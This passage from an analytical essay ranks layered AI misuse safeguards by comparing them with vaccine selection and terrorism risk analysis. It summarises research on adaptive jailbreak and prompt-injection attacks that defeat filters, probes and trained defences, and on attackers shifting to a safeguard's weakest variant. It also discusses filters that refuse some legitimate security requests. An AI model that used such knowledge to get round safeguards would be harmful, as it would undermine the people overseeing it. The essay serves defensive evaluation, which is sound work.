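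Two other features suit incident response better than averaging. Assessors can raise but not lower a jailbreak's calculated level. This makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond, but it tends to push weights upwards. Grades also depend on what other tools can do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that could find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, gets a high grade, but one that finds it today gets CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

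The grades can show which variants deserve more weight, but not exactly how much more, so a developer could calculate the ranking with several multipliers and see whether the top-ranked safeguard changes.

### Adding a safeguard to one already in place

Suppose the developer has already deployed X and can afford one more safeguard. Marginal protection now matters more than expected protection, because the new safeguard is useful only against attacks that get past X. If the two safeguards fail independently within each variant, then:

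marginal protection = Σ(frequency × X's miss rate × new safeguard's block rate)

| Variant | Attacks that get past X, per 1,000 | Y stops | Z stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 16.5 |
| B | 30 | 22.5 | 18 |
| C | 80 | 56 | 76 |
| Total | 140 | 102.5 | 110.5 |

Z adds 0.1105 and Y adds 0.1025, so the safeguard that ranked last on its own is the better addition. X and Z together stop about 97% of attacks and at least 96% of every variant, while X and Y together stop only 76% of C. (Choosing between safeguards at random can also raise the worst case.)

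The miss rates of X and Z have to be multiplied within each variant before averaging across variants. Just under 3% of attacks get past both safeguards. Multiplying their overall miss rates, 14% for X and 39.5% for Z, gives 5.5%, which is too high because each safeguard is strong where the other is weak.

Meijers and colleagues use a stricter rule to calculate the differential protection of vaccines. Applied to safeguards, their rule gives Z no credit against A or B, where X is already stronger, and credits Z against C with the difference between 95% and 20%. Z's marginal protection is then 0.075 and Y's is 0.050, so the order is the same but the gains are smaller.

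For two filters, the vaccine rule would mean that the weaker one never catches an attack that the stronger one misses. The rule therefore gives the lowest marginal protection that the two block rates allow. Under the independence formula, the second filter is just as likely to catch an attack that the first one missed as any other attack.

The model's own refusal training is also a safeguard, so even the first filter needs a marginal score. In tests on a Llama 2 model, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded without it. A simple check for unusual text blocked only 295, but it was more useful because many of those would have succeeded.

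Some filters may have this problem. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), internal harmfulness scores were lower for successful attacks than for other harmful prompts, so a threshold on those scores blocks many attacks that would have failed anyway.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that Anthropic added to a working system, in which Claude writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation after each response. At a 1% false-positive rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. That figure measures agreement with the classifier, and a copy of the classifier would have scored 100% without detecting anything new. Since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of marginal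 protection.

### Safeguards that fail together

The independence assumption may not hold. If two layers see the same input and miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the failures are independent. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks would then get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% would get past both. The correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal.

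A small correlation between safeguards' failures can change which safeguard to add. If Z's failures had a correlation of 0.07 with X's in every variant, while Y's stayed independent of X's, Z would lose its advantage over Y. If Y's failures had the same correlation with X's as Z's did, Z would remain ahead.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to measure this on seven safeguards. They used two filters that look for unusual text, two probes, a separate guard model that classifies harmful content, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that makes several slightly altered copies of a message and takes a majority vote over the replies. Their main tests used 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak safety training. An automated search tailored attacks to each safeguard, and they ran every search three times. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

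- the overlap between the requests that get past each safeguard when the attacker tailors a separate prompt to each one
- the overlap between failures when both safeguards see the same prompt, which is what the formula needs
- the share of attacks that get through when the attacker targets the whole stack

For the first, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates that differed by up to 0.094. Only five of all 21 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not distinguish any pair from repeated attacks on an unprotected model, and the correlations may not reflect a shared weakness.

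Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered, whatever the safeguard. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation among those 15 pairs. The finding means that the experiment could not attribute the overlap to particular combinations of safeguards. The safeguards still did not fail independently, since the correlations were far from zero.

For the second quantity, the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Four left the model's reply unchanged on nearly every prompt, which is the main reason they failed on the same prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

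The third test is the most relevant to a developer. The guard model provided most of the protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards.

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 64.7% |
| Stack, predicted from separate tests | 47.3% |
| Stack, measured | 57.3% |

More than half of the predicted improvement disappeared when the researchers combined the safeguards. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

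The guard model cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests, still had a 19% success rate with about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have put far too high a block rate in the table.

The models in this study were small and old, and most of the safeguards were weak, so a leading developer's safeguards might combine better. The method is also little help with strong safeguards, which fail too rarely for anyone to estimate how their failures correlate. Ten candidates make 45 possible pairs, and few developers could test them all thoroughly. A developer could sensibly use the independence formula to narrow the list, then test the remaining combinations as complete systems.

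### How certain the ranking is

All the inputs to the ranking are estimates, so a developer should check how wrong they would have to be to change it. X is 15 points better than Y against both A and B, and 50 points worse against C. If C's share of attacks is c, X's lead in expected protection is:

0.15 × (1 − c) − 0.50 × c = 0.15 − 0.65c

X therefore leads as long as C makes up less than about 23% of attacks, regardless of how the rest are split between A and B. Reserving 10% of the forecast for unseen variants makes little difference, because Y would overtake X only if its block rate on those variants were at least 77 percentage points higher than X's.

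The next step is to give each estimate a range. Suppose the forecast is about as reliable as a random sample of 20 attacks, two of which used C, and testers measured each block rate on 100 independent attempts. A computer can draw plausible frequencies and block rates from these ranges, calculate the ranking, and repeat this thousands of times. A Dirichlet distribution is a common choice for the frequencies because it makes them add up to 100%. X would rank above Y in about 93% of the draws.

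The choice of a second safeguard is much less certain. Z's lead over Y as an addition to X is only 0.8 percentage points, and it disappears if C makes up less than about 6% of attacks. Under the same forecast, there is about a one in three chance that C's share is that low. Even if the frequencies were exactly right, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about −0.4 to 2.0 points.

A developer could decide in advance to report a tie if the lead is below one percentage point, or if the chance that the leader is really ahead is below 90%. By this rule X beats Y, but Y and Z tie as additions to X. The developer can then choose between them on cost, or collect more data on C's share. Harm weights can also break the tie. If C does ten times the harm, Z remains the better addition as long as C makes up at least about 0.7% of attacks.

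Testing both options on the same requests can also help break a tie. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the voting method lowered attack success from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts. Of these, 43 succeeded only without voting and 15 only with it. The other 242 had the same result in both conditions, so the comparison depends on the 58 that differed. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if voting made no difference (p = 0.0003).

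Larger samples don't remove errors caused by the test's design. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that uses fictional scenarios. In the original test, the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies per request and the fictional attack only one, and the rewriting attack did better by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five replies, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack did worse by 50 points.

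Grading can cause a similar problem. The automated grader in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. A developer can recalculate the ranking under each reasonable set of testing rules and report a tie if the top safeguard changes.

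### False refusals as a cost

Holding every candidate to the same limit on false refusals, which *Measuring the Wrong Thing* also recommends, doesn't work for a safeguard with no adjustable threshold, such as a system prompt. The developer can instead put a price on false refusals:

net benefit = harm prevented − k × extra false refusals

Here k is the harm of one false refusal relative to the harm of one ordinary successful attack. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 attacks, and that adding Y to X causes 1,000 extra false refusals while adding Z causes 2,000. Z stops eight more attacks than Y but causes 1,000 more false refusals, or 125 for each extra attack stopped. The developer should choose Z only if one successful attack does more harm than 125 false refusals. If attacks with C do ten times the harm of ordinary attacks, Z prevents as much additional harm as stopping 188 ordinary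 attacks, and causes about five extra false refusals for each.

What counts as a false refusal is partly a policy decision. Anthropic's filters for its Fable 5 model have a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless and low-risk cybersecurity requests to catch more dangerous ones. The company made this margin larger than on earlier models. A security researcher whose legitimate request falls inside it doesn't get an answer, even if the filter is working as intended. Self-assessment runs after Claude has responded, so a false alarm there may use a reviewer's time without refusing anyone an answer.

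A stack's false refusals also need to be tested directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their seven safeguards 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of these requests between them, including eight that the model refused without any safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through when tested alone. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the layers, since the system prompt and the voting method both change how the model generates its replies. The stack would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests.

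## Checking whether attackers will respond to the safeguard

So far the ranking has used the same forecast for every candidate. In the worked example, variant C makes up 10% of attacks whether the developer deploys X, Y or Z. But X misses 80% of attacks that use C, so attackers who notice this have a good reason to use C more. X's score of 0.86 might then hold only briefly after deployment.

Pathogens respond to vaccines too, some much more than others. Vaccination has had little clear effect on the mix of influenza strains, but it has greatly changed the mix of pneumococci, bacteria that can cause meningitis.

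### Influenza responds mostly to infection

Meijers and colleagues measured how strongly immunity favours escape mutations, using H3N2 sequences from 1968 to 2020. In the main antigenic regions of haemagglutinin, mutations that changed the protein were about three times as likely as silent mutations to take over the whole virus population. Outside the antigenic regions, they were less than half as likely as silent mutations to do so.

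This immunity can come from infection or vaccination. Factories can make about 1.5 billion doses of seasonal influenza vaccine a year. Even if people received all of them, a vaccine that is 40% effective would protect only about 7% of the world's population. Past infections have left far more people with some immunity.

*Estimating Vaccine-Driven Selection in Seasonal Influenza* (Wen, Bell and colleagues, 2018) tried to isolate the vaccine's effect on which strains circulate by comparing the United States, where average vaccination coverage was about 43%, with Europe, where it was about 14%. If vaccination has such an effect, strains that the vaccine protects poorly against should be relatively more common in the United States. The paper's model multiplies each strain's share by 1 − coverage × effectiveness, the fraction of people the strain can still infect. Canadian studies estimated effectiveness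 at 33.5% against H3N2, 57.6% against influenza B and 73% against H1N1.

| Ratio | Predicted (US, Europe) | Observed (US, Europe) |
|---|---|---|
| H3N2 to H1N1 | 1.25, 1.06 | 1.34, 0.97 |
| H3N2 to influenza B | 1.14, 1.04 | 1.06, 1.23 |

The first comparison matched the predicted direction, and the second went the opposite way. A third comparison found a much larger difference than the same simple model predicts. In 2014–15 the vaccine had no measurable effect against one H3N2 clade and was about 52% effective against another. The first clade was 18.3 times as common as the second in the United States, but only 0.86 times as common in Europe. The ratio of the first clade to the second was therefore about 21 times as high in the United States as in Europe, while the model predicts that it would be only about 1.2 times as high. The model leaves out indirect effects, but most of the gap probably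 had other causes, such as which viruses happened to arrive first.

Genetic data have a similar problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary patterns of pH1N1 and H3N2 in relation to vaccine use*, examined positions in the haemagglutinin gene that varied between 2011 and 2020. At 53% of these positions in H1N1 and 33% in H3N2, the virus moved away from the vaccine strain, as expected if vaccination were driving selection. But the vaccine strain resembles viruses that many people have already caught, so immunity from infection would favour the same change. Across 24 countries, the size of the change rose with vaccination coverage at only 12 of 85 positions in H1N1 and 18 of 89 in H3N2.

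Evidence from individual patients also suggests that vaccination has little effect on influenza's evolution. *Vaccination has minimal impact on the intrahost diversity of H3N2 influenza viruses* reports that new variants in the antigenic sites were no more common in vaccinated patients than in unvaccinated ones, although some animal experiments had found rapid selection. The review *Beyond clinical trials* attributes influenza's antigenic evolution mainly to natural infection and finds little evidence that vaccines have changed it over the long term.

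A recent model suggests that the effect could still matter. Rouzine (2026), in *Vaccination accelerates the race of influenza virus against collective immunity*, calculates that vaccination slows evolution by reducing transmission but also speeds it up by favoring mutants that escape the vaccine. In earlier models, which followed a single mutating site, the slowing effect was larger. Rouzine's model allows many sites to mutate at once, and in it vaccination speeds up evolution overall if the vaccine is one amino-acid change behind the virus and protects against a narrow range of variants. If only the latest vaccination leaves lasting immunity, a vaccine that matches the virus or is slightly ahead of it slows evolution instead.

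Even if Rouzine is right, this may barely affect how one season's candidates rank. Faster evolution over many years would make every forecast harder, but the ranking changes only if choosing one candidate over another changes next season's clade shares. There is little sign of this for influenza, so researchers can reasonably use the same forecast for every candidate.

### Pneumococcal vaccines change the mix

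*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the pneumococcus, usually lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of young children, but it sometimes invades the blood or the lining of the brain. It has more than 100 serotypes, which differ in the sugar capsule around the cell. Each component of a pneumococcal conjugate vaccine generally protects against one serotype. The first of these vaccines, PCV7, covered seven serotypes, and its successor, PCV13, covered 13.

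France introduced PCV7 from 2003 and PCV13 in 2010. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Assad, La and colleagues, 2026) tracks pneumococcal serotypes there until 2023, using swabs from 12,144 children with ear infections and national records of invasive disease. The PCV7 serotypes almost disappeared. Six serotypes that only PCV13 covered became more common, then declined once children received PCV13. Serotypes in neither vaccine replaced them, and the proportion of children carrying some pneumococcus stayed roughly stable.

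Invasive disease in children still fell by about 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000. Vaccine makers had chosen the serotypes that most often cause invasive disease, so the serotypes that replaced them were less dangerous on average. Results elsewhere have been less favourable. According to the review *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats*, the total burden in older age groups had returned to its earlier level a decade after PCV7's introduction. Choi, Jit and colleagues (2011) found in *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales* that replacement was faster there than in the United States, which earlier British modelling had used as a guide.

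Assad and colleagues attributed 82% of the pattern of change in France to existing families of bacteria changing serotype, rather than to families with non-vaccine serotypes replacing the others. The first explanation also predicted which serotypes would cause disease in 2022–23 much better, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.09. For AI misuse, the equivalent question is whether the same attackers change their methods or other attackers take their place.

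### Choosing a vaccine for the mix it will create

Once a vaccine changes the mix, ranking candidates by the old mix can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are three serotypes, with these invented figures:

| Serotype | Children carrying it | Invasive cases per 100,000 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 10 |
| Q | 20% | 2 |
| R | 10% | 20 |

Before vaccination, there are 5.4 cases per 100,000 children. At those frequencies, a vaccine against P alone would prevent 3.0 cases and a vaccine against P and Q would prevent 3.4, so the second looks better.

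Now suppose that the remaining serotypes fill the vacant space in proportion to how common they already were. With the vaccine against P alone, 40% of children carry Q and 20% carry R, which gives 4.8 cases. Adding protection against Q raises this to 12 cases, because Q no longer competes with R and 60% of children carry R. The proportional rule is a simplification, but *Evaluating post-vaccine expansion patterns of pneumococcal serotypes* (Phillips, Warren and colleagues, 2020) found that serotypes more common before vaccination tended to rise more afterwards.

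Researchers have accounted for this kind of response when selecting vaccines. Nurhonen and Auranen (2014), in *Optimal Serotype Compositions for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination under Serotype Replacement*, assumed that a vaccine changes which serotypes people carry, but not each serotype's chance of causing disease per carrier. Colijn, Corander and Croucher (2020), in *Designing ecologically optimized pneumococcal vaccines using population genomics*, went further by simulating how the bacterial population would evolve under each vaccine and searching for the designs that left the least disease.

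With 64 serotypes in Maela, a refugee camp in Thailand, about 100 trillion vaccine designs were possible, and simulating them all would have taken 19,000 years, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Tailor-made vaccines could almost halve rates of serious bacterial disease*. The researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier simulation results to choose the next design to try. For infants in Maela, the model predicted less disease if the vaccine left out some of PCV13's serotypes, for the same reason as Q in the example. For Massachusetts, it predicted that a vaccine against 20 serotypes would do better than PCV13. Both predictions come from simulations, and they show how strongly the best design depends on the local population.

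An AI developer can use the same method by scoring each safeguard against the attacks expected once that safeguard is in place. But the pneumococcal model includes competition between serotypes for room in the same noses, and jailbreaks don't compete this way. Blocking one attack doesn't make room for another, so the total number of attacks can fall.

### How attackers differ from pathogens

An attacker can look at a refusal, guess what caused it and change that part of the attack, whereas an influenza virus relies on chance mutations. Knowing how the safeguard works makes this easier. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an automated attack got past a defence called MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of its design, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

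Attackers can also change faster than viruses. Influenza subclade K took months to become dominant, while the distillation campaign described earlier redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within a day. Attackers can also share a jailbreak with thousands of strangers, whereas a virus passes an escape mutation mainly to its descendants. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set. An automated search succeeded on 69% of those tests. A typical participant would have done worse than the group, but the group's result is more relevant if people share their successes.

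Finally, an attacker who can't get help from one AI system may try another company's system or settle for a different crime. The first developer's logs would then show a successful block, even though some of the harm still happened elsewhere.

### Static tests can hide large weaknesses

Static tests use attacks fixed before the safeguard was known, while adaptive tests use attacks that are changed in response to it. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences. For most of them, the reported attack success rate in the original tests was near zero.

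| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added or rearranged instructions | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | Up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the defences that relied on instructions had let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. For one of the trained models, the reported attack success rate on the same benchmark was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the grader.

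These results don't mean that a typical attacker succeeds 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. In the filter tests, the attack also received the filter's confidence score, which a deployed system might not reveal. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. The benchmarks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

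A later comparison found a smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested defences of the same four types on two small models. For each defence, they took the success rate of the most effective attack. On one model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against static attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

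The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests covered only 40, which the researchers picked from the more vulnerable ones to save computing time. This selection probably exaggerates the gap between the static and adaptive results. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cases.

He and colleagues also built a defence that trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's original task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. This is encouraging because it suggests that defences can differ under adaptive attack as well as under static attack. But the same team designed and tested the defence, and as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that a stronger attacker would fail too.

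### When attackers copy what worked

The worked example can show how much attackers' responses affect the ranking. Safeguard X blocks 95%, 90% and 20% of variants A, B and C, Y blocks 80%, 75% and 70%, and Z blocks 55%, 60% and 95%. The forecast shares of A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Suppose first that attackers invent nothing and simply copy attacks that succeeded. In each round, a variant's new share is its old share multiplied by its success rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%:

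new share = (old share × miss rate) / Σ(old share × miss rate)

With X in place, the products are 0.03 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.08 for C, which add up to 0.14. C's share therefore rises from 10% to 57% (0.08/0.14) in one round and to 93% in the next.

| Expected protection | At deployment | After one round | After two rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
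| Y | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

X goes from first to last in a single round. Y hardly changes because its block rates are similar, so copying successful attacks does little to change the mix. In general, the average miss rate rises in the first round by:

variance of the miss rates / average miss rate

where both use the forecast shares. For X this is 0.0489/0.14, or about 0.35. For Y it is 0.0011/0.225, or 0.005. A safeguard with an uneven profile loses more, especially if its average miss rate is low.

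Wen and colleagues' model of influenza uses the same multiplication: it calculates the block rate as coverage × effectiveness. Even a 73% effective vaccine given to 43% of people blocks only about 31% of a strain's opportunities to infect, whereas X applies to every user and blocks 95% of A. This difference helps explain why the same kind of selection could change the mix of attacks much faster than the mix of influenza strains.

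It is extreme to assume that every attacker copies whatever works. If only some copy and the rest keep to the original mix, X stays ahead of Y after one round as long as fewer than about 25% copy. Nobody knows how long a round lasts, but it could be hours on an active forum or months among people who don't talk to each other. Copying also can't create a variant that nobody has tried, so the assumption leaves out directed search for new variants.

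### When attackers switch to the weak spot

A different assumption is that some attackers find a safeguard's weakest variant and move straight to it. The switching share, s, is the fraction of attacks that do this. If E is a safeguard's expected protection under the original forecast and W is its worst-case protection, then:

protection after switching = (1 − s) × E + s × W

For X this is 0.86 − 0.66s, and for Y it is 0.775 − 0.075s. Setting them equal gives 0.085 = 0.585s, so Y overtakes X when s is above about 0.145. The threshold for any two safeguards, where the first has the higher average and the second has the higher worst case, is:

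s* = (E₁ − E₂) / [(E₁ − E₂) + (W₂ − W₁)]

The numerator is what the developer loses on average by choosing the second safeguard, and the other term in the denominator is what the developer gains in the worst case.

| Switching share | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.695 | 0.756 | 0.591 |
| 50% | 0.530 | 0.738 | 0.578 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.550 |

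In the first example of two safeguards, the threshold was about 23%. A developer only needs to judge whether s is above or below the threshold, not estimate s exactly.

The formula can also help break the earlier near-tie between Y and Z as the safeguard to add to X. On average, X and Z blocked only 0.8 percentage points more attacks than X and Y. But X and Z block at least 96% of every variant, while X and Y block only 76% of C. If 10% of attacks switch to the variant that each pair blocks least, the lead grows to 2.7 points. Z is then the better addition on both average and worst-case protection, provided the safeguards fail independently.

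Adaptive tests affect W because a successful adaptive attack may add a new variant with a lower block rate than any in the table. If the same developer found that adaptive attackers got past both X and Y 95% of the time, W would be 0.05 for each. X would then stay ahead at any switching share below 100%, although both scores would fall sharply. If adaptive attackers got past X 95% of the time and Y only 71% of the time, Y would overtake X at a switching share of about 26%. Weakness under adaptive attack therefore changes the ranking only if some candidates are weaker than others. Testers must also put the same effort into attacking each candidate, as the next section discusses.

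### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) presents a general theory of this problem, in which predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, applicants may respond to a bank's credit score by changing whatever the score measures. The theory distinguishes two properties that would be the same if nobody responded.

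Let D(a) be the mix of attacks that results from deploying safeguard a. Safeguard a is *performatively optimal* if no other safeguard b would protect better against D(b) than a does against D(a). It is *performatively stable* if no other safeguard would protect better against D(a) than a does.

A stable safeguard may still be a worse choice than another. Suppose that after a developer deploys safeguard P, attackers settle on a mix of attacks of which P blocks 60% and Q would block 50%. P is stable because switching to Q looks worse against that mix. But if deploying Q would lead attackers to a different mix, of which Q blocks 80%, Q would be the better choice. The developer can't learn this from data collected while P is in place.

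In the worked example, the answer depends on the switching share:

| Switching share | Optimal safeguard | Stable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 14.5% | X | X |
| About 14.5% to 40% | Y | Y |
| Above about 40% | Y | None |

At a switching share of 50%, a developer who always chooses the best safeguard for the latest mix of attacks alternates between X and Z. With X in place, C makes up 55% of attacks, so Z ranks first, with a predicted score of 0.78. After the developer deploys Z, attackers move to A, and Z scores only 0.58. X then ranks first, with a predicted score of 0.91, but scores 0.53 once deployed. Y would have scored 0.74 throughout, but it never ranks first against the latest attacks.

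Copying can mislead a developer who has already chosen the right safeguard. If Y is in place, one round of copying produces a mix of attacks of which Y blocks 77% and X would block 83%. A developer who looks only at these logs would replace Y with X, and after another round of copying, X's protection would fall well below Y's.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable choice if the mix responds weakly enough and the loss is suitably smooth and curved. Under similar conditions, the stable choice is also close to the optimal one. Their theorem covers models that a developer can adjust continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to a short list of safeguards. The example behaves similarly, though, since the same safeguard is both optimal and stable when few attackers switch.

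### The dispute over terrorism probabilities

Risk analysts argued about a closely related question after the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism in 2006. The department used an event tree, in which each branch represents a step such as choosing a biological agent or a target. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, and the department multiplied the probabilities along each path.

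A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee argued that terrorists choose their actions and may change them when defences change, so analysts should model their decisions instead of treating them as fixed probabilities. It advised the department to correct the problems before basing decisions on the assessment.

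Louis Anthony Cox made a broader argument the same year in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. That formula multiplies the chance of an attack by its chance of success and the resulting damage. Cox pointed out that the three numbers may be correlated, because attackers may prefer targets that are easier to hit or where an attack would do more damage. He also argued that scoring risks one at a time doesn't show how best to divide a budget between defences, because the defences' benefits can overlap.

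Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method was likely to be enough, but that event trees could still be useful alongside others. A defender doesn't know what terrorists want, what they know or how well they plan, and a probability can express that uncertainty without implying that terrorists act at random. Models that assume a perfectly rational attacker also need assumptions about these unknowns.

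The critics' main point applies to AI safeguards. Expected protection multiplies a variant's frequency by its block rate, and the two become linked once attackers look for weaknesses. Cox's point about budgets also applies, so marginal protection matters when a developer adds a second safeguard.

Despite the critics' argument, a developer can still make a separate forecast for each candidate safeguard, as Colijn and colleagues did for vaccines, and express uncertainty about attackers as a range for the share who will switch. AI developers also have an advantage over bioterrorism analysts, because they see many attempts at common kinds of misuse and can check whether attackers switch. For rare and very harmful misuse, they have little more evidence than the bioterrorism analysts did.

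### How many attackers actually respond

The evidence so far shows much more about what capable attackers can do than about how many real attackers do it. No published study seems to have measured the switching share for a deployed AI safeguard.

Several findings suggest that many attackers respond slowly or not at all. Jailbreak prompts from 2023 were still circulating in 2026, and many survey respondents who had tried a jailbreak said they were testing limits or amusing themselves. Such people have little reason to spend days defeating a new filter. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still recommend filters as one layer of defence, partly because filters block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

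A paper by He and colleagues cites an analysis which found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine earlier strategies. If attackers respond to the safeguard in the same way, some will switch to variants already in the developer's table, and the switching calculation will describe their behavior fairly well. But a new combination of familiar strategies can still defeat a filter.

Other evidence suggests that serious attackers do switch. The company that redirected its distillation traffic within a day was well organised and had a strong motive. Old prompts could also remain online long after serious attackers have stopped using them. The switching share therefore probably differs between groups. It could be close to zero for curious users and high for people seeking help with a weapon. A single figure for all attacks would mostly reflect the curious users because there are more of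 them.

Attackers who give up reduce the harm, but they can also make the ranking more sensitive to switching among those who stay. Suppose that of 1,000 attackers, 500 give up, 100 switch to C and 400 carry on as before, each making one attempt. X lets through 136 attacks, almost as many as the 140 it would let through if nobody responded, and Y lets through 120. When half of the attackers give up, Y overtakes X once about 7% of the original attackers switch, compared with 14.5% when none give up.

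A developer could measure the switching share by introducing a safeguard for a random half of accounts and comparing the attacks from each half. If C makes up 10% of attacks without X and 19% with it, then:

s = (0.19 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.10

If the half with X had 500 recorded attacks and the 10% figure were known accurately, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 14%, just narrow enough to keep X ahead of Y. The developer would need to detect C equally well in both halves, using something other than X, because X misses most attacks of that kind.

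The experiment could still underestimate how much attackers will respond to the safeguard. Attackers need time to find a weakness, and a two-week test may end before they do. Some may have accounts in both halves of the experiment and use the unprotected one. A developer could reduce the first problem by paying outside testers to attack the protected version during the trial. The developer would learn from their results which weaknesses attackers could find, and from the logs how many attackers had found them so far.

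## Choosing between the average, the worst case and rules in between

If the switching share hasn't been measured, a developer has to choose between X, Y and Z without knowing how attackers will respond. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choices like this, each suited to a different kind of attacker. In the worked example, the best choice is X under some rules and Y under others.

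### Five rules applied to the same three safeguards

In this table, b is a safeguard's block rate against a variant, f is the variant's forecast share, E is expected protection and W is worst-case protection.

| Rule | Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected protection | Σ f × b | **0.860** | 0.775 | 0.605 |
| Maximin | lowest b | 0.200 | **0.700** | 0.550 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | largest b* − b | 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.40 |
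| Hodges–Lehmann, ε = 0.1 | (1 − ε)E + εW | **0.794** | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| Hodges–Lehmann, ε = 0.2 | (1 − ε)E + εW | 0.728 | **0.760** | 0.594 |
| Worst nearby forecast, δ = 0.1 | lowest Σ f′ × b | **0.785** | 0.765 | 0.565 |
| Worst nearby forecast, δ = 0.2 | lowest Σ f′ × b | 0.710 | **0.755** | 0.560 |

Here b* is the highest block rate any candidate achieves against the variant, and f′ is any forecast obtained by moving at most a fraction δ of all attacks from one variant to another.

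Ranking safeguards by expected protection makes sense if attackers use each variant as often as forecast, no matter which safeguard they face. If every attacker instead finds and uses the variant that the safeguard protects against least, it makes sense to use maximin, which picks the safeguard whose lowest protection against any variant is highest. Maximin doesn't use the forecast, so a variant that one attacker in a million uses can decide the ranking.

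Minimax regret doesn't use a forecast either. For each variant, the developer calculates how far each safeguard falls short of the best candidate, then picks the safeguard whose largest shortfall is smallest. X falls 75 points short against C, while Y never falls more than 25 points short. This rule suits a developer who expects one variant to dominate but can't tell which. Oddly, the result depends on which candidates are compared. Dropping X would leave Y and Z tied, each with a largest shortfall of 25 points, even though the protection they offer hasn't changed.

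The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed their compromise in 1952 for people who have some past experience but don't fully trust it. The formula is the same as the one for attackers who switch, with ε in place of the switching share, so Y again overtakes X when ε is about 0.145. In most uses, ε expresses how much a person distrusts a forecast, and the right value is hard to determine. For safeguards, ε is the switching share, which a developer can try to measure.

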